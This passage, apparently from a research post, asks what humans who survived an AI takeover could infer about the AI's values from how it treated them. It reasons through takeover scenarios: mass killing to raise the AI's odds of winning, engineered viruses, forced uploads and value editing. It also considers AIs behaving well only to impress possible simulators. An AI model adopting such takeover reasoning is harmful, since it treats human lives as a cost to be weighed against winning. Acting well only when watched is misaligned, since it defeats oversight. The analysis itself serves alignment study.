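An AI that cared about humans might still kill a great many of them. Sparing us after it has won would mean giving up perhaps a billionth of cosmic resources, but sparing us while the outcome is in doubt could mean giving up far more. If killing everyone would raise its chance of winning from 95% to 96%, sparing us would mean giving up, on average, 1% of the universe, which is ten million times as much. An AI willing to give up at most a millionth of the universe for our sake would kill everyone in that situation.

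Greenblatt thinks that a very small motive to keep humans alive would do little to reduce deaths from the takeover itself, though a large one could. In cases where the AI's later industrial growth did not cause extinction, he guesses that the takeover would kill about 25% of people on average and would have a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Some of his readers thought this was too low. One argued that an AI only slightly cleverer than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Once it had enough robots, the reader said, it could greatly simplify the rest of its plan by releasing an engineered virus. Another thought the AI might start a nuclear war, especially if it feared another AI would take over first.

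Greenblatt replied that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless and that a nuclear war would probably kill fewer than a quarter of people. His critics answered that the leaders of a coup want people to rule over, while an AI doesn't need any. Greenblatt also argued that an AI might do better by gathering power gradually. Mass killing early would provoke a strong response, and by the end the AI might be so far ahead that killing people would hardly affect its chances.

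Suppose that in 40% of takeovers the AI can win only by killing everyone, and that AIs of every kind do so. In the other 60%, they behave as in the first example. Being spared is then just as informative as before, because the extra killing reduces every kind of AI's chance of sparing us by the same proportion. But an outside observer would learn much less from extinction. With *t* at 0.05, extinction lowers the chance that the AI has broad values from 20% to 12%, instead of to 3%. With *t* at 0.75, it lowers that chance to 18%, instead of to 10%.

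An AI that chose a riskier takeover to avoid killing people would give us much better evidence of care than one that merely spared us afterwards. The hope of a reward could hardly explain that choice. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi proposes reducing an AI's reward in proportion to the number of people it killed, but no AI would give up 1% of the universe to protect a reward of 10 planets. The survivors would still have to know that killing people would have made the takeover less risky, because the AI might have been too powerful to need to kill anyone, or might have wanted human allies for a while.

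### Signs to look for

Survivors couldn't tell from sparing alone whether the AI had broad values or narrow care, which here includes a rule against killing. They would also have to consider how it treated them and everything else within its reach. The table gives the behaviour one might expect from each motive. Nobody has tested these predictions, which extend arguments mostly about whether an AI would spare us at all.

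| What to look at | Broad values | Narrow care | Payment or insurance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people or stored copies | Living people, perhaps many new ones | Living people, if the AI respects their wishes | Copies, unless the payers want living people | Living people, until machines can replace them |
| Autonomy or editing | Freedom, with some pressure to improve | Freedom from an AI that respects wishes, editing from one that just likes humans | Whatever the payers want | Close control |
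| Resources beyond the minimum | Often generous | Usually little | No more than the payment covers | Enough to keep people working |
| Animals and other weak minds | Good treatment of many kinds | Good treatment of all existing minds, or only of humans | Good treatment if the payers ask for it | Neglect, unless they are useful too |
| Persistence once no trader remains | Continues | Continues | Stops, unless the AI has bound itself | Stops once people are not needed |

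### Living people or copies in storage

The longest exchange between Arnold and Greenblatt was about whether an AI that wanted to trade would keep anyone alive. Arnold thought stored copies would give the AI more options. When it had to decide, it would not yet have built its largest computers, and it would be unsure who was out there, what they would pay, or whether such trade was possible. It could offer copies to almost any buyer and rebuild the solar system later if a buyer wanted that. It would disappoint only the few buyers who insisted on the original, unbroken version.

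Storing humans could also raise their price. Arnold imagined curious zookeepers bidding against altruists for the same humans. Some buyers might prefer a pristine copy to a population that had developed in poor conditions for millions of years.

Greenblatt answered that storing people as brain scans would save the AI very little. The AI would have to spend time rounding people up whether it scanned their brains or put them in shelters. After that, giving humans a whole star would use less than one part in 10^20 of all galactic resources. He also expected that anyone who compensated the AI for saving humans would mainly want to satisfy those humans' preferences, and many people would regard a forced upload as death. Arnold accepted that the initial delay was the main question, but he still thought aliens could want so many different things that their wishes were unlikely to match those of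 people now alive. Their respect for our choices might be closer to our respect for a tree's choices than for a dog's.

Another reader pointed out that the AI could leave the copies switched off until it met someone who valued them, which might never happen. Greenblatt agreed that copies that never run again are dead. But running a few of them would use so little of the AI's resources that he expected the AI to do it if it had any motive to.

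This disagreement directly affects *t*, the chance that an indifferent AI would leave humans *alive*. Suppose trade would give such an AI a reason to preserve humanity in some form 75% of the time. If Arnold is right, and it kept living people in only a third of those cases, *t* would be 0.25. Finding ourselves alive would then raise the chance of broad values from 20% to 38%. If Greenblatt is right that payers would want living people, *t* would stay closer to 0.75, and we would learn much less from being alive.

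An AI that cared about humanity but not about particular humans could kill everyone now alive and restart humanity when it was convenient. In a comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov describes how a very stingy superintelligence could do this without even uploading anyone. It would need only genetic data, archives of the internet and a society of AIs pretending to be human, who would raise the first new generation. An AI that kept today's people instead would seem to care about individuals, or to be dealing with someone who did.

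### Freedom and editing

In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways an AI could care slightly about humans without leaving them free. It might keep people apart to stop them from killing one another. It might put everyone's digitized minds into a simulated world and leave them alone, and the first people to master that world would become its permanent dictators. Or it might let humanity grow and change, but keep nudging it towards the AI's strange preferences.

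Survivors who noticed such nudges could learn more about the AI's wider goals than if it had left them alone. If people became gentler and more curious over many generations, the AI might share those human values. If they lost interest in one another and became obsessed with prime numbers, the AI's own interest in prime numbers might explain what it was building elsewhere. But the AI could also have edited them so that they did not notice the change or did not mind it.

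Complete freedom would be more pleasant for us, but it would make the AI's motive harder to infer. An AI might leave us free because it respected the wishes of existing beings, or because it hoped to collect the planets Matolcsi offers. He would give only two planets, instead of 10, to an AI that ran people as digital copies, so an AI that had read his essay and wanted all 10 would also leave people in their own bodies.

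### Gifts, animals and time

Since a star is worth so little to an AI that controls galaxies, giving one to humans would show hardly any generosity. The commenter who thought care so unlikely imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each living human it kills, gains 10 from letting humans use a star and gains 1,000 from using the star itself. Killing everyone would lose it eight billion units, far more than the solar system is worth to it, so it would not kill us just to use the Sun. But it would never give us a star we did not need. (By Ord's figures, a month's delay would lose it at least 17 trillion units, so the commenter's AI would need to care about 2,000 times as much before it accepted even that.)

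A much larger gift would be harder to explain by trade or narrow care. An AI acting only for Matolcsi's maximum reward of 20 planets would lose far more than it gained by letting humans use a thousand galaxies as they liked. Suppose 30% of AIs with broad values might make such a gift, along with 10% of those with narrow care and 1% of indifferent ones. With these invented numbers and *t* at 0.25, the gift would raise the probability of broad values from 38% to 78%. Most of the remaining probability would be on AIs devoted to humans that cared about little else.

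The condition in which an AI left Earth could also be evidence of its motives. Greenblatt thinks that putting people in shelters would probably delay the AI by less than a month, while leaving Earth intact would probably delay it by less than a year, but possibly by as many as three. An AI that accepted the longer delay might care about forests and whales itself, or it might know that the people living there, or their rescuers, care about them. One reader noted that an AI that also cared about other species would have to give up much more to protect them all, partly because ecosystems are hard to disentangle. Greenblatt thought an AI would naturally come to care more about humans than about other animals.

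How the AI treated digital minds it had made would tell us more about its projects in other galaxies than how it treated animals would. If it gave its digital workers rest, freedom and something to enjoy, we would have evidence about the kind of life it was willing to spread.

Time would rule out some motives sooner than others. If humans were still alive a century after machines could do all their work, usefulness would be a poor explanation for why the AI had spared them. Ruling out that it was keeping us to sell to distant aliens could take many millions of years. Ruling out acausal trade might be impossible, because the AI never observes its trading partners and so could never see them leave. An AI that had bound itself to protect us would keep doing so whatever it later came to expect. Only an AI that was free to change its mind, and had no reason to expect anything in return from anyone,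 would show that it cared about us by continuing to spare us.

The survivors should also avoid treating these signs as independent. An AI that thought simulators might be watching would have a reason to do well on every visible test. If it let people live freely, looked after the whales and made no edits, a wish to impress the simulators could explain all three.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

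There is a limit to what the survivors could learn about the AI's motives by watching it, however long they watched. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this limit for machines that try to work out what humans want, and the same reasoning applies when humans try to work out what a machine wants.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, an agent has a reward function, which scores each action in each situation and so represents what the agent wants. It also has a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer can see only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that would produce the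 same behaviour whatever the agent wanted. This is true even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

For an AI that had spared humanity, all of these explanations would fit what people saw:

- It wants humans to live, and it plans well.
- It wants humans to die, but it plans so badly that it always does the opposite of what it should.
- It wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
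- It wants to perform exactly the actions it does perform, and it never looks ahead.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help rule out the last three, though most people would dismiss them as needlessly contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. If we take the program for the first explanation and reverse both what the AI wants and how the planner responds to it, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. A program for either of the last two explanations can be nearly as short as any that fits the behaviour, because it can be built from the behaviour itself in a few simple steps.

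Realistic explanations of an agent tend to be longer because they have to include its particular weaknesses. For example, an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would need to include that difference and thousands of others.

To choose between explanations, an observer needs assumptions that do not come from the behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They think a few modest ones might be enough to infer the rest from data. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share some such assumptions.

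We can reasonably assume that an AI that has just defeated humanity is good at getting what it wants. This rules out an AI that wants us dead but always fails to kill us. It does not separate an AI that wants humans to live from one that wants paperclips and believes that simulators reward mercy, because an observer can't see the AI's goals or its beliefs. An observer could tell the two apart by watching the AI in a situation where it was certain that nobody would reward mercy. The signs in the table are attempts to find such situations, but survivors could not arrange one, and one might never arise.

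The assumptions people use to judge one another may mislead them about an AI. When a stranger is kind to us, we can safely guess that they also enjoy music and get bored by repetition, because nearly everyone does. Someone who inferred an AI's other values from its mercy in the same way would be assuming that mercy accompanies the same values in an AI as it does in humans, which is what they were trying to find out.

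The 20%, 15% and 65% in the first example are also assumptions, and the survivors could not work them out by watching the AI, however long they watched. The figures would have to come from evidence about how training forms an AI's values, such as the experiments on whether values in language models come in bundles. If developers had kept good records of the AI's training, or researchers had examined its internal workings before it took over, the survivors might learn more from those files than from observing centuries of good treatment.
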